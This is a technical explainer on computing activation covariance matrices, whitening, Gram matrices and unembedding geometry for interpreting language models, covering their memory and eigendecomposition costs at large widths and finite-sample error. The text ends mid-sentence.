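# Computing with covariance matrices, whitening and large-vocabulary unembeddings in the geometric analysis of language models

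## The matrices that geometric analysis of language models builds

Geometric interpretability uses directions, distances and subspaces to describe what a language model represents. A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and geometric analysis treats each vector as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers ask, for example, whether the points for the twelve months lie on a circle, or whether adding one fixed vector takes masculine nouns to their feminine counterparts. To answer such questions, they stack many vectors into matrices and apply linear algebra. The size of those matrices depends largely on how many coordinates the model's internal vectors have and how many entries its vocabulary has.

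### From tokens to scores

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It replaces each token with a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the hidden width, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer a hidden state. "Activation" is a looser term for any intermediate vector.

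The feed-forward block uses a different width, $D$. In the Llama-style design that *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes, the gate and up matrices map the hidden state from $d$ coordinates to $D$, and the down matrix maps the result back to $d$. An analyst can therefore collect vectors at either width, and the choice matters because $D$ is usually several times $d$.

After the last layer the model normalizes the hidden state $h$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row of $d$ numbers for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The product gives one score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

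$$z = W_U h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Each row of $W_U$ is a vector in the same space as $h$, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with $h$. Hidden states and tokens can be compared geometrically because they share this space.

One freedom in the formula matters for everything that analysts compute from $W_U$. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so subtracting the same vector from every row of $W_U$ changes no probability. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, verified this on real models: the shifted matrices reproduced the original predictions to a divergence of about $10^{-9}$. Training on next-token predictions therefore cannot pin down the component that all rows share. (Gemma 4 is a partial exception, since it passes its logits through a further nonlinear function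 before the softmax, and the shift then needs a small correction.)

The table gives the dimensions of five open-weight models, that is, models whose parameters anyone can download.

| Model | Hidden width $d$ | Feed-forward width $D$ | Layers | Vocabulary size $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 32 | 128,256 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 53,248 | 126 | 128,256 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 5,376 | 21,504 | 60 | 262,144 |
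| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 4,096 | 2,048 per expert | 43 | 129,280 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 7,168 | 3,072 per expert | 61 | 129,280 |

For the Llama models, the widths and depths in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) agree with a copy of the 405B configuration file on Hugging Face. The paper rounds the vocabulary to 128,000, so the exact count comes from Kadav and colleagues, who read it from the official configuration. The Gemma row comes from a copied configuration file, also on Hugging Face. Its vocabulary size times its width, 262,144 × 5,376, is 1.41 billion, which matches the number of embedding parameters that Google DeepMind reports for this model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

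*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the DeepSeek widths and depths. The vocabulary size for Pro comes from a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face, and the size for Flash comes from the matching defaults in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*.

Both DeepSeek models split the feed-forward block into many small "experts". V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer, from which a router picks six for each token, plus one that every token uses. A single token activates 7 × 3,072 = 21,504 feed-forward coordinates, the same number as Gemma's $D$, while the whole layer has over a million. Only the tokens that the router sends to an expert contribute to that expert's statistics. The hidden width is also ambiguous, because the V4-Pro configuration on Hugging Face sets a "hyper-connection" multiplier of four, which means that the model keeps four parallel residual streams. An analyst has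 to decide whether to study one stream, some mixture, or all 28,672 coordinates together.

Vocabulary size $V$ does not grow in proportion to width $d$, so a computation that is difficult on one model because of $d$ may be difficult on another because of $V$. Llama 3.1 405B has about eight vocabulary entries per hidden coordinate, and Gemma 4 31B has about 49. The ratio exceeds 100 in the small Gemma 4 E4B, which Kadav and colleagues list with a width of 2,560. Vocabularies have also grown quickly, from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 202,048 in Llama 4, according to Kadav and colleagues.

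### Concepts as directions

Most geometric analysis rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. A classic example comes from word vectors, where roughly the same offset leads from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". If $v$ is a unit vector in a concept's direction, the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how strongly the hidden state $h$ expresses that concept. Adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$, which is called steering, should push the model's output toward the concept.

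How far the hypothesis holds is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version faces counterexamples, since several language models represent the days of the week on a circle and others represent numbers on a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that feature.

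Even favorable results depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier reading hidden states distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers labeled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers who make a claim about linear representation must name the model, layer, feature and dataset. They add that reading a concept off a hidden state does not show that the model uses it in later computation.

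A covariance matrix depends on the model, the layer and the text that the analyst ran through the model, so a different corpus gives a different matrix. It also measures only variance along straight lines. Points evenly spaced on a circle have the same variance in every direction of their plane, and so do points that evenly fill a disc. An analyst can therefore use a covariance matrix to find the plane that contains the weekdays, but not to tell whether they form a ring or a filled disc.

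### The activation matrix and what follows from it

Suppose an analyst runs text through a model and records the hidden state at one layer for $N$ tokens. Stacking these vectors as rows gives the activation matrix $X$, with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. The mean $\mu$ is the average row, and subtracting it from every row gives the centered matrix $X_c$. Two $d \times d$ matrices then summarize the data, the activation covariance $\Sigma$ and the second-moment matrix $M$:

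$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} X_c^{\top} X_c, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N} X^{\top} X = \Sigma + \mu\mu^{\top}$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $\Sigma$ is the covariance between coordinates $i$ and $j$, and the diagonal holds the variances. Some papers divide by $N-1$, which makes no practical difference for large samples. The variance of the data along any unit vector $u$ is $u^{\top}\Sigma u$, which makes the matrix useful when concepts are treated as directions.

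Because $\Sigma$ is symmetric, it has an eigendecomposition $\Sigma = Q\Lambda Q^{\top}$. The columns of $Q$ are the eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to each other. The diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are the eigenvalues, which give the variance along each eigenvector. The eigenvalues in descending order form the spectrum. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes a symmetric matrix as a rotation into the eigenvector basis, a stretch along each axis, and a rotation back.

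The singular value decomposition (SVD) computes the same directions directly from the data. It factors $X_c$ as $USQ^{\top}$, where $U$ has perpendicular unit columns and $S$ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. Substituting this into the definition of $\Sigma$ shows that each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by $N$. The $N \times N$ Gram matrix $G = X_c X_c^{\top}$ contains the dot products between all pairs of centered tokens. It equals $US^2U^{\top}$, so its non-zero eigenvalues are those of $\Sigma$ multiplied by $N$.

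Four tokens in a model of width two are enough to see all of this:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ 4 & 0 \\ 2 & -6 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mu = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad X_c = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \\ -1 & -3 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & -6 \\ -6 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance has eigenvalue 8 along $(1, 1)$ and eigenvalue 2 along $(1, -1)$. The squared singular values of $X_c$ are 32 and 8, which are the covariance eigenvalues multiplied by $N = 4$. The 4 × 4 Gram matrix has eigenvalues 32, 8, 0 and 0.

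The second-moment matrix has the same two eigenvectors in the opposite order, with eigenvalue 20 along $(1, -1)$ and 8 along $(1, 1)$. The mean lies along $(1, -1)$ and contributes 18 of the 20. Without centering, an analyst would mistake the location of the data for its main direction of variation. Some methods use the uncentered matrix on purpose, including ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in feed-forward weights. Feucht points out that ROME's derivation produces an uncentered covariance, which its developers estimate from 100,000 sampled vectors.

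Since $\Sigma$ and $G$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, an analyst can work with whichever matrix is smaller. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) uses hidden states for month names, years and US states from every layer of Gemma 2 2B, whose width is 2,304. For the twelve months, the Gram matrix is 12 × 12 while the covariance is 2,304 × 2,304, and after centering at most eleven eigenvalues are non-zero. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) has one vector for each of 5,000 nouns, so for Gemma 2 9B, whose width is 3,584, the covariance is the smaller matrix. With a corpus of a million tokens, the covariance is far smaller than the Gram matrix, which would have a million rows and columns.

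### What analysts read from the matrices

Principal component analysis finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are called the principal directions. In the toy example, the direction $(1, 1)$ accounts for 8 of the 10 units of variance. Analysts plot hidden states along the top two or three principal directions, or discard the other directions before further computation.

The spectrum also gives an effective dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data occupies. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, which is 100/68, or about 1.5, for the example. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) uses two other measures to compare trained networks. The effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized eigenvalues, is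 about 1.65 here, and the number of components needed for 90% of the variance is 2. All three are legitimate summaries of the same two eigenvalues, so a claim about "the dimension" of a representation means little unless the analyst names the formula.

Whitening rescales the data along the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix until the covariance is the identity. It sends the four centered tokens of the example to the corners of a square, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. This changes angles as well as lengths, which matters for judging whether two concepts are independent. The coordinate axes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular before whitening, but afterwards their cosine is −0.6 because the two coordinates are positively correlated in the data. Whether two concept directions are orthogonal therefore depends on the inner product. One influential proposal, the causal inner product, uses the covariance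 of the rows of $W_U$ instead of the covariance of activations.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ lets an analyst interpret directions and hidden states in terms of tokens. Multiplying $W_U$ by a concept direction ranks the tokens that the direction promotes. Multiplying it by a hidden state from a middle layer roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there, though this estimate may be inaccurate because training fits $W_U$ to the last layer.

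### Four shapes

These tools produce matrices of four shapes. The $d \times d$ matrices include the activation covariance and the second-moment matrix, both of which have $D \times D$ counterparts inside the feed-forward block. They also include the covariance of the rows of $W_U$, which has the same form but, as Feucht stresses, comes from the model's weights alone and needs no text. Adding the same vector to every row of $W_U$ leaves the softmax output unchanged. It also leaves this covariance unchanged, because centering removes the added vector, but it does change the uncentered product $W_U^{\top}W_U$.

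The unembedding matrix is $V \times d$. Its entries are fixed parameters, so an analyst loads them once and doesn't need to estimate anything.

Decoding many hidden states gives a (tokens) × $V$ matrix, with one row per token of text and one column per vocabulary entry, so its size grows with both the corpus and the vocabulary.

Comparing every vocabulary entry with every other gives a $V \times V$ matrix. The Gram matrix $W_U W_U^{\top}$ and the covariance of the logits, $W_U \Sigma W_U^{\top}$, both have this shape. For Llama 3.1 405B, each would be $128{,}256 \times 128{,}256$ but have at most 16,384 non-zero eigenvalues, because $W_U$ has only $d$ columns. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, which describes how the softmax probabilities respond to small changes in the logits, has no such limit on its rank, but the vector $p$ determines all its entries.

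## Memory and time costs of the activation covariance matrix

The activation covariance $\Sigma$ has $d^2$ entries, regardless of how much text is used to estimate it. For one layer of a typical model, it fits easily on a single graphics processor (GPU). Memory or time requirements grow when an analyst needs the matrix for every layer at once, works with the wider feed-forward vectors, or repeats the decomposition throughout a training run.

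### Accumulating the matrix batch by batch

The formula $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} X_c^{\top} X_c$ seems to call for storing the whole activation matrix first. For a million tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, whose hidden width is 16,384, one layer's activations take 65.5 GB in 32-bit numbers, at four bytes each. The analyst can avoid storing them, because the product $X^{\top}X$ is a sum with one term per token:

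$$X^{\top} X = \sum_{t=1}^{N} x_t x_t^{\top}$$

Once a token's term is in the sum, the program can discard the vector $x_t$. It keeps only a token count $N$, a running sum of vectors $s$ and a running sum of outer products $S$. When a batch of $N_b$ tokens with activations $X_b$ arrives, it updates all three:

$$N \leftarrow N + N_b, \qquad s \leftarrow s + X_b^{\top}\mathbf{1}, \qquad S \leftarrow S + X_b^{\top} X_b$$

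Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so $X_b^{\top}\mathbf{1}$ adds up the batch's rows. After the last batch, the totals give everything that the definitions require:

$$\mu = \frac{s}{N}, \qquad M = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{S}{N} - \mu\mu^{\top}$$

Memory use falls from $N \cdot d$ numbers to about $d^2$, plus room for one batch, whenever the corpus has more tokens ($N$) than the model has coordinates ($d$).

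The four-token example from the previous section shows the procedure at work. Suppose that the tokens $(6,-2)$ and $(4,0)$ arrive first, and $(2,-6)$ and $(0,-4)$ second. The outer-product sums for the two batches are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 52 & -12 \\ -12 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -12 \\ -12 & 52 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding them and dividing by 4 gives the second-moment matrix, which has 14 on the diagonal and −6 off it. Subtracting $\mu\mu^{\top}$, with $\mu = (3,-3)$, gives the covariance matrix, which has 5 on the diagonal and 3 off it, as before.

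Statisticians call the three totals $N$, $s$ and $S$ sufficient statistics, because the likelihood of a Gaussian distribution depends on the data only through them. Activations are not Gaussian, but the totals are still sufficient to compute the mean, covariance, spectrum, principal directions and whitening map. Other analyses, such as finding which tokens lie at the far end of a principal direction, require the individual vectors, so an analyst who kept only the totals has to run the model again.

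Totals from different texts can be added together, so an analyst can keep one set per topic or language and combine them later. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use this to isolate the part of a weight matrix that serves one concept. For an image classifier, they accumulate one uncentered sum for pictures of cats and another for the remaining nine classes, both in a single forward pass. Their formula needs no other information about the inputs. They report that this reduces memory from $O(Nd)$ to $O(d^2)$. The saving shrinks as the number of concepts grows, because each concept needs its own sum. At a width of 4,096, a thousand concepts would take 67 GB per layer.

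*AA-SVD* (Sinha and Fleuret, 2026) extends the idea to pairs of vectors. The method compresses a model layer by layer, so each layer receives an input $x'$ that differs slightly from the original input $x$. The solution uses only the sums of $x x'^{\top}$ and $x' x'^{\top}$. Sinha and Fleuret note that the computation it requires does not depend on the number of calibration tokens $N$, but this excludes building the sums, which still takes time proportional to $N$. The altered inputs are available only after the earlier layers have been compressed, so a single pass through the model cannot collect the sums for every layer.

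Streaming has one numerical trap. When a coordinate's mean is large and its spread small, $S/N - \mu\mu^{\top}$ subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Take a coordinate with mean 1,000 and variance 0.01. Its mean square is 1,000,000.01, but 32-bit numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart, so the variance disappears in the rounding. The analyst can accumulate in 64-bit numbers at twice the memory, or keep a centered sum $C$ and merge each batch with a correction for the difference between the means:

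$$C \leftarrow C + C_b + \frac{N N_b}{N + N_b}(\mu_b - \mu)(\mu_b - \mu)^{\top}$$

Here $N$ and $\mu$ are the count and mean before the merge. Leaving out the last term is a serious mistake. In the example, each batch's covariance matrix, centered on that batch's own mean, has 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, and so does the average of these matrices. The true covariance between the two coordinates is +3, and the positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the batch means.

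### A budget for Llama 3.1 405B

The table shows what the matrices of Llama 3.1 405B take in 32-bit numbers, with the activations of a million tokens for comparison.

| Quantity | One layer | All 126 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream covariance, 16,384 × 16,384 | 1.07 GB | 135 GB |
| Feed-forward covariance, 53,248 × 53,248 | 11.3 GB | 1.43 TB |
| Stored residual-stream activations | 65.5 GB | 8.26 TB |
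| Stored feed-forward activations | 213 GB | 26.8 TB |

The model's weights occupy about 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Storing a residual-stream covariance matrix for every layer adds a sixth to that, which anyone who can run the model can probably accommodate. The feed-forward covariance matrices together need more memory than the model's weights. Half of the entries in $\Sigma$ are redundant because it is symmetric, but most fast routines work on the full matrix.

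The 1.43 TB is avoidable because the feed-forward matrices don't all have to be stored at the same time. A program can run the whole corpus through the first ten layers, compute the spectra of their matrices, then delete the matrices and save only the hidden states from layer ten. It can start the next ten layers from those hidden states, so no layer has to run twice. Ten feed-forward matrices take 113 GB, and the saved hidden states for a million tokens take another 65.5 GB on disk.

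Building the matrices takes time as well as memory. Adding one token's outer product at width $n$ takes about $2n^2$ operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. Over all 126 layers, that comes to 68 billion operations per token for the residual stream and 714 billion for the feed-forward blocks. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 810 billion. Accumulating covariances adds about 8% to that arithmetic for the residual stream and 88% for the feed-forward blocks. A routine that computes only one triangle of the symmetric update halves both figures.

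### Joining layers, and the Gram matrix

Some analyses join the hidden states from all layers into one vector, whose width is the number of layers times $d$. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, do this to find directions that correspond to styles of mathematical reasoning. They average the hidden states over each worked solution, join the averages across layers, and apply principal component analysis to a pool of 50,000 solutions. One of their models is Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, so each solution becomes a vector of 131,072 coordinates.

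The covariance matrix of activation vectors joined across all 32 layers would take 68.7 GB. The within-layer matrices form 32 blocks along its diagonal and account for only 2.1 GB of that. The other entries relate coordinates in different layers, and they make the memory required grow with the square of the depth. For Llama 3.1 405B, the joined vectors have more than two million coordinates, and their covariance matrix would take 17 TB.

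With 50,000 vectors, the $N \times N$ Gram matrix $G$ gives the same spectrum and takes 10 GB for either model. An eigenvector $u_i$ of $G$ also leads back to a principal direction, through

$$q_i = \frac{X_c^{\top} u_i}{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the corresponding singular value of $X_c$. This last step needs the activations again, so the analyst has to keep them or recompute them.

The covariance and the Gram matrix grow in different ways. A new token adds a term to the covariance and leaves its size unchanged, whereas it adds a row and a column to the Gram matrix, and filling these requires the vectors of all the earlier tokens. A new layer enlarges the joined covariance but merely adds a term to the Gram matrix:

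$$G = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} X_c^{(\ell)} X_c^{(\ell)\top}$$

An analyst can therefore build the joined Gram matrix one layer at a time. For Llama 3.1 405B and 50,000 solutions, this reduces the activations held at once from 413 GB to 3.3 GB.

The Gram matrix suits collections of prompts or sentences, where each item contributes one vector. In a second study, Kang and colleagues use one hidden state from layer 15 of Mistral-7B for each of 1,494 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The Gram matrix would take 9 MB and the covariance matrix 67 MB, so either is easy to store. With one vector for each of a million tokens, the Gram matrix would take 4 TB.

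### What an eigendecomposition costs

A standard eigenvalue routine for a dense symmetric $n \times n$ matrix first reduces it to tridiagonal form, in which only the diagonal and the entries next to it can be nonzero. The routine applies about $n$ reflections, each of which zeroes the entries outside this band in one column and the matching row. The reduction takes about $\frac{4}{3}n^3$ operations. Finding the eigenvalues of the tridiagonal matrix takes time proportional to $n^2$, which is negligible by comparison.

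If the analyst also wants eigenvectors, the routine first computes those of the tridiagonal matrix, which takes up to about $\frac{4}{3}n^3$ operations. It then applies the reflections in reverse to convert them to the original coordinates, which takes another $2n^3$. The full decomposition therefore takes up to three and a half times as much arithmetic as the eigenvalues alone. The eigenvectors are necessary for whitening and principal directions, but not for an entropy-based effective rank, which depends only on the eigenvalues.

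The participation ratio doesn't need a decomposition at all. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the trace of $\Sigma$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared entries of $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\sum_{i,j}\Sigma_{ij}^2}$$

In the toy example, the trace is 10 and the squared entries add up to $25 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 68$, which gives the same 100/68 as before. An analyst who needs only this ratio can compute it in one pass over the matrix and skip the cubic-time computation.

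Memory during the decomposition depends on the same choice. In LAPACK, the standard library for dense linear algebra, the divide-and-conquer routine for symmetric matrices needs workspace for about $2n^2$ numbers when it computes eigenvectors and about $2n$ when it does not. Including the matrix itself, computing eigenvectors takes 3.2 GB at width 16,384 and 34 GB at width 53,248. Computing only the eigenvalues at the larger width would take little more than the 11.3 GB that the matrix occupies. A call that preserves its input needs memory for one more copy of the matrix.

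Library size limits also fall within this range. Many LAPACK builds use 32-bit integers, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The eigenvector workspace size exceeds that limit from $n = 32{,}767$, and the number of matrix entries does from $n = 46{,}341$. The residual stream covariance of Llama 3.1 405B is well below both thresholds, but the model's feed-forward covariance and the 50,000-row Gram matrix are above both, so they need a build with 64-bit integers.

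The feed-forward matrix is 3.25 times as wide as the residual-stream matrix, and the arithmetic grows with the cube of the width, so computing its eigenvalues takes 34 times as many operations, about 200 trillion against 6 trillion. A modern GPU can perform 200 trillion operations in seconds, but the classical reduction cannot run at that speed. Half of its arithmetic consists of matrix-vector products, and for each reflection the GPU has to read the whole remaining matrix from memory. At 2 terabytes per second, roughly the rate of an NVIDIA A100, the reading alone takes about 1.5 seconds at width 16,384 and 50 seconds at width 53,248. These times are calculated lower bounds, and real runs take longer. Some newer routines avoid much of the memory traffic by first reducing the matrix to a narrow band.

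### Measured overhead in GPT-2

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, timed the complete procedure while training a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch. They compare the feed-forward vectors before and after the block's nonlinear function, so each layer yields two 3,072 × 3,072 covariance matrices. Each matrix takes 36 MB (in binary megabytes, as in the paper), so holding both for all 12 layers would take 864 MB. Their program handles one layer at a time and deletes the matrices after extracting the eigenvalues, which limits the matrices' peak memory to 72 MB. It stores the activations in ordinary computer memory until the GPU needs them.

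Each logging step took 14.41 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. That includes moving the activations to the GPU, building 24 covariance matrices, finding their eigenvalues, computing the summary measures and clearing memory, and works out to about 0.6 seconds per matrix. Logging every 200 training steps added 6.4% to the training time, and logging every 1,000 steps added 1.3%. Over the full run of 41,000 steps, logging every 200 steps takes about 49 minutes and 4,920 eigenvalue computations, while logging every 1,000 steps takes about 10 minutes. Jha and Reagen conclude that approximation is irrelevant at this scale.

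Their timings of faster variants suggest that the eigenvalue computation accounts for only part of the running time. Computing every decomposition from 5% of the tokens takes 9.89 seconds. Keeping all the tokens but replacing each decomposition with a randomized method of rank 256 takes 10.28 seconds. Each change saves less than a third of the original 14.41 seconds, so a good deal of that time is probably fixed overhead. Both changes also alter the measured spectra, sometimes badly. The text describes PyTorch's function for symmetric matrices, but a comment in the timing script names the slower function for general matrices, so there is some doubt about which one they timed.

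Jha and Reagen timed only the width of 3,072, although their memory table extends to 6,144. Scaling their 0.6 seconds by the cube of the width gives a pessimistic estimate for larger matrices, since fixed overhead does not grow that fast and GPUs handle large matrices more efficiently than small ones. Together with the bandwidth figures, this puts the eigenvalues of one Llama 3.1 405B matrix in a wide range:

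| Matrix | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | All 126 layers, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 16,384 | 1.5 seconds | 90 seconds | 3 minutes to 3 hours |
| Feed-forward, 53,248 | 50 seconds | 52 minutes | 1.8 hours to 4.6 days |

Even the upper estimates are manageable for a single analysis, and the layers are independent, so several GPUs can share them. The range is too wide for planning anything larger, but a test run on one matrix would resolve the uncertainty. In an earlier paper, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, the same researchers (Jha and Reagen, 2025) studied models of up to 250 million parameters and also listed eigenvalue computations "at extreme scales" as a possible difficulty, without saying at what width it would begin.

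### Are explicit matrices prohibitive above 4,096?

A much lower threshold appears in work on compression. In *Beyond Variance*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) use Fisher-aligned compression, which chooses the directions of activation space to keep by how strongly they affect the model's loss. The method uses three $d \times d$ matrices per layer: the covariance of the activations, the covariance of the loss gradients, and the cross-covariance between the two. They describe computing such matrices explicitly as "prohibitive" for wide layers, which they say often means $d > 4096$ in modern models, and use a randomized sketch instead.

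The paper gives no memory figure for the claim, and the arithmetic doesn't support it at the stated width. One matrix at $d = 4096$ takes 67 MB, and all three take 201 MB. Keeping all three for each of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B would take 6.4 GB, less than half of the 14.2 GB that the paper reports for the uncompressed model in use. A full eigendecomposition at this width needs about 320 billion operations, as many as a seven-billion-parameter model needs to process 23 tokens. The compression method solves a harder, generalized eigenproblem, but that multiplies the number of operations by only a small factor.

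The paper's own diagnostic points the same way. To decide which layers need the more expensive treatment, Shihab and colleagues compute a score $\rho$ that measures how closely activations and gradients vary together:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_{xg} \rVert_F}{\lVert \Sigma_{xx} \rVert_F^{1/2}\, \lVert \Sigma_{gg} \rVert_F^{1/2}}$$

The subscripts $x$ and $g$ stand for activations and gradients, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The paper estimates all three matrices from 4,096 calibration samples and reports the score for every layer of Mistral-7B, so forming the matrices was evidently feasible. The score doesn't require an eigendecomposition, so the results don't show how long one would have taken.

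The claim is more convincing for feed-forward blocks, where the relevant width is $D$. In Llama 3 8B, which the paper also compresses, $D$ is 14,336. One matrix takes 822 MB, three take 2.5 GB, and three for every layer take 79 GB, about five times the size of the model's weights. A program that kept the matrices for all layers in memory at once would run out of memory on most single GPUs, but finishing each layer before starting the next reduces the requirement to 2.5 GB plus workspace.

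Repeated decompositions can take a lot of GPU time even when a single one takes little. Tracking the feed-forward spectra of Llama 3.1 405B at 205 points during training, as in the denser GPT-2 schedule, would take 15 days of GPU time by the lower estimate and about two and a half years by the upper one. Meta trained the model on as many as 16,000 GPUs, so it could spare either amount. A university group repeating the analysis on saved checkpoints might not be able to, and would have reason to look at fewer layers or fewer checkpoints before giving up exact spectra.

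Models with many experts have thousands of small covariance matrices instead of one wide one. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each expert is as wide as the feed-forward block in GPT-2. The model has 385 experts in each of 61 layers, so it needs 23,485 covariance matrices, which take up 887 GB in total. If computing the eigenvalues of each matrix takes 0.6 seconds, as it does for GPT-2, the full set would take about four hours on one consumer GPU. Treating all the experts in a layer as a single block would instead produce a matrix with 1.18 million rows, which would take 5.6 TB to store.

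## Estimating a covariance matrix from a finite sample of tokens

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the $N$ tokens that the analyst ran through the model, but most claims about a model's geometry concern a much larger population, such as all English web text. We write $\Sigma_*$ for the covariance over that population. Jha and Reagen describe the covariance of a complete training batch as exact because they use every token in the batch. It is exact for that batch but only estimates $\Sigma_*$, and the estimate can be poor even when the matrix is easy to store and compute.

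If the tokens are independent draws and the analyst divides by $N-1$, every entry of $\Sigma$ is correct on average. But the largest sample eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small, because an eigendecomposition picks out directions in which the sampling errors reinforce one another.

### Fewer tokens than coordinates

After centering, $N$ vectors span at most $N-1$ dimensions, so when $N$ is no larger than $d$, at least $d-N+1$ eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are exactly zero. Kang and colleagues ran 1,494 jailbreak prompts through Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096, and at least 2,603 of the resulting eigenvalues are zero. These zeros are not evidence that the model leaves those directions unused, because any other 1,494 prompts would also give at least 2,603. A matrix with zero eigenvalues has no inverse, so an analyst who wants to whiten the data must first discard directions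 or add a ridge term.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Having more tokens than coordinates usually removes the exact zeros, but it leaves a good deal of error. In 1967 the mathematicians Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how much for a simple case. Suppose that all coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance 1, so that $\Sigma_*$ is the identity and every true eigenvalue is 1. Let $d$ and $N$ grow while their ratio $q = d/N$ stays fixed. For $q \le 1$, the distribution of the sample eigenvalues approaches the density

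$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi q \lambda}, \qquad \lambda_{\pm} = (1 \pm \sqrt{q})^2$$

between $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and zero elsewhere. For a width of 4,096, the law gives these values:

| Independent tokens $N$ | $q$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3,277 |
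| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 3,935 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0041 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 4,079 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00041 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 4,094 |

With four tokens per coordinate, the largest sample eigenvalue is nine times the smallest, even though the true eigenvalues are all equal. Keeping every sample eigenvalue within about 10% of its true value takes roughly 420 tokens per coordinate, or 1.7 million tokens at this width.

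The individual entries of the first matrix are fairly accurate. For Gaussian data, the variances on the diagonal have a standard error of about 1%, and the other entries typically differ from zero by less than 0.01. But the matrix has almost 17 million entries, and their small errors add up along some directions. The estimate is therefore good enough for measuring the variance along a direction fixed in advance, such as a steering vector from a separate dataset, but much less reliable for a direction found by decomposing the same matrix.

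Models with many experts need far more text. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a routed expert receives one token in 64 on average, so a corpus of a million tokens leaves about 15,600 for estimating the covariance of 3,072 coordinates. If the true eigenvalues were all 1, the sample eigenvalues would range from 0.31 to 2.08, nearly as wide a range as in the first row of the table.

The covariance of real activations is not the identity, so their eigenvalues need not lie between these limits. A more general form of the law relates the sample spectrum to any true spectrum. *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) reviews this form and methods for getting a better estimate from the sample.

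### Bias in the participation ratio

The 3,277 in the table follows from the formula in the previous section, which divides the squared trace by the sum of all squared entries. The trace and the sum of the squared diagonal entries are both about 4,096. Without sampling error, the off-diagonal entries would be zero. With it, each has a mean square of $1/N$, and together they add about $4{,}096^2/16{,}384 = 1{,}024$ to the sum. The participation ratio is then $4{,}096^2/5{,}120$, or about 3,277.

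Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a general approximation for data that covers only some inputs and some neurons. An analyst of a language model sees every coordinate, so the term for missing neurons drops out:

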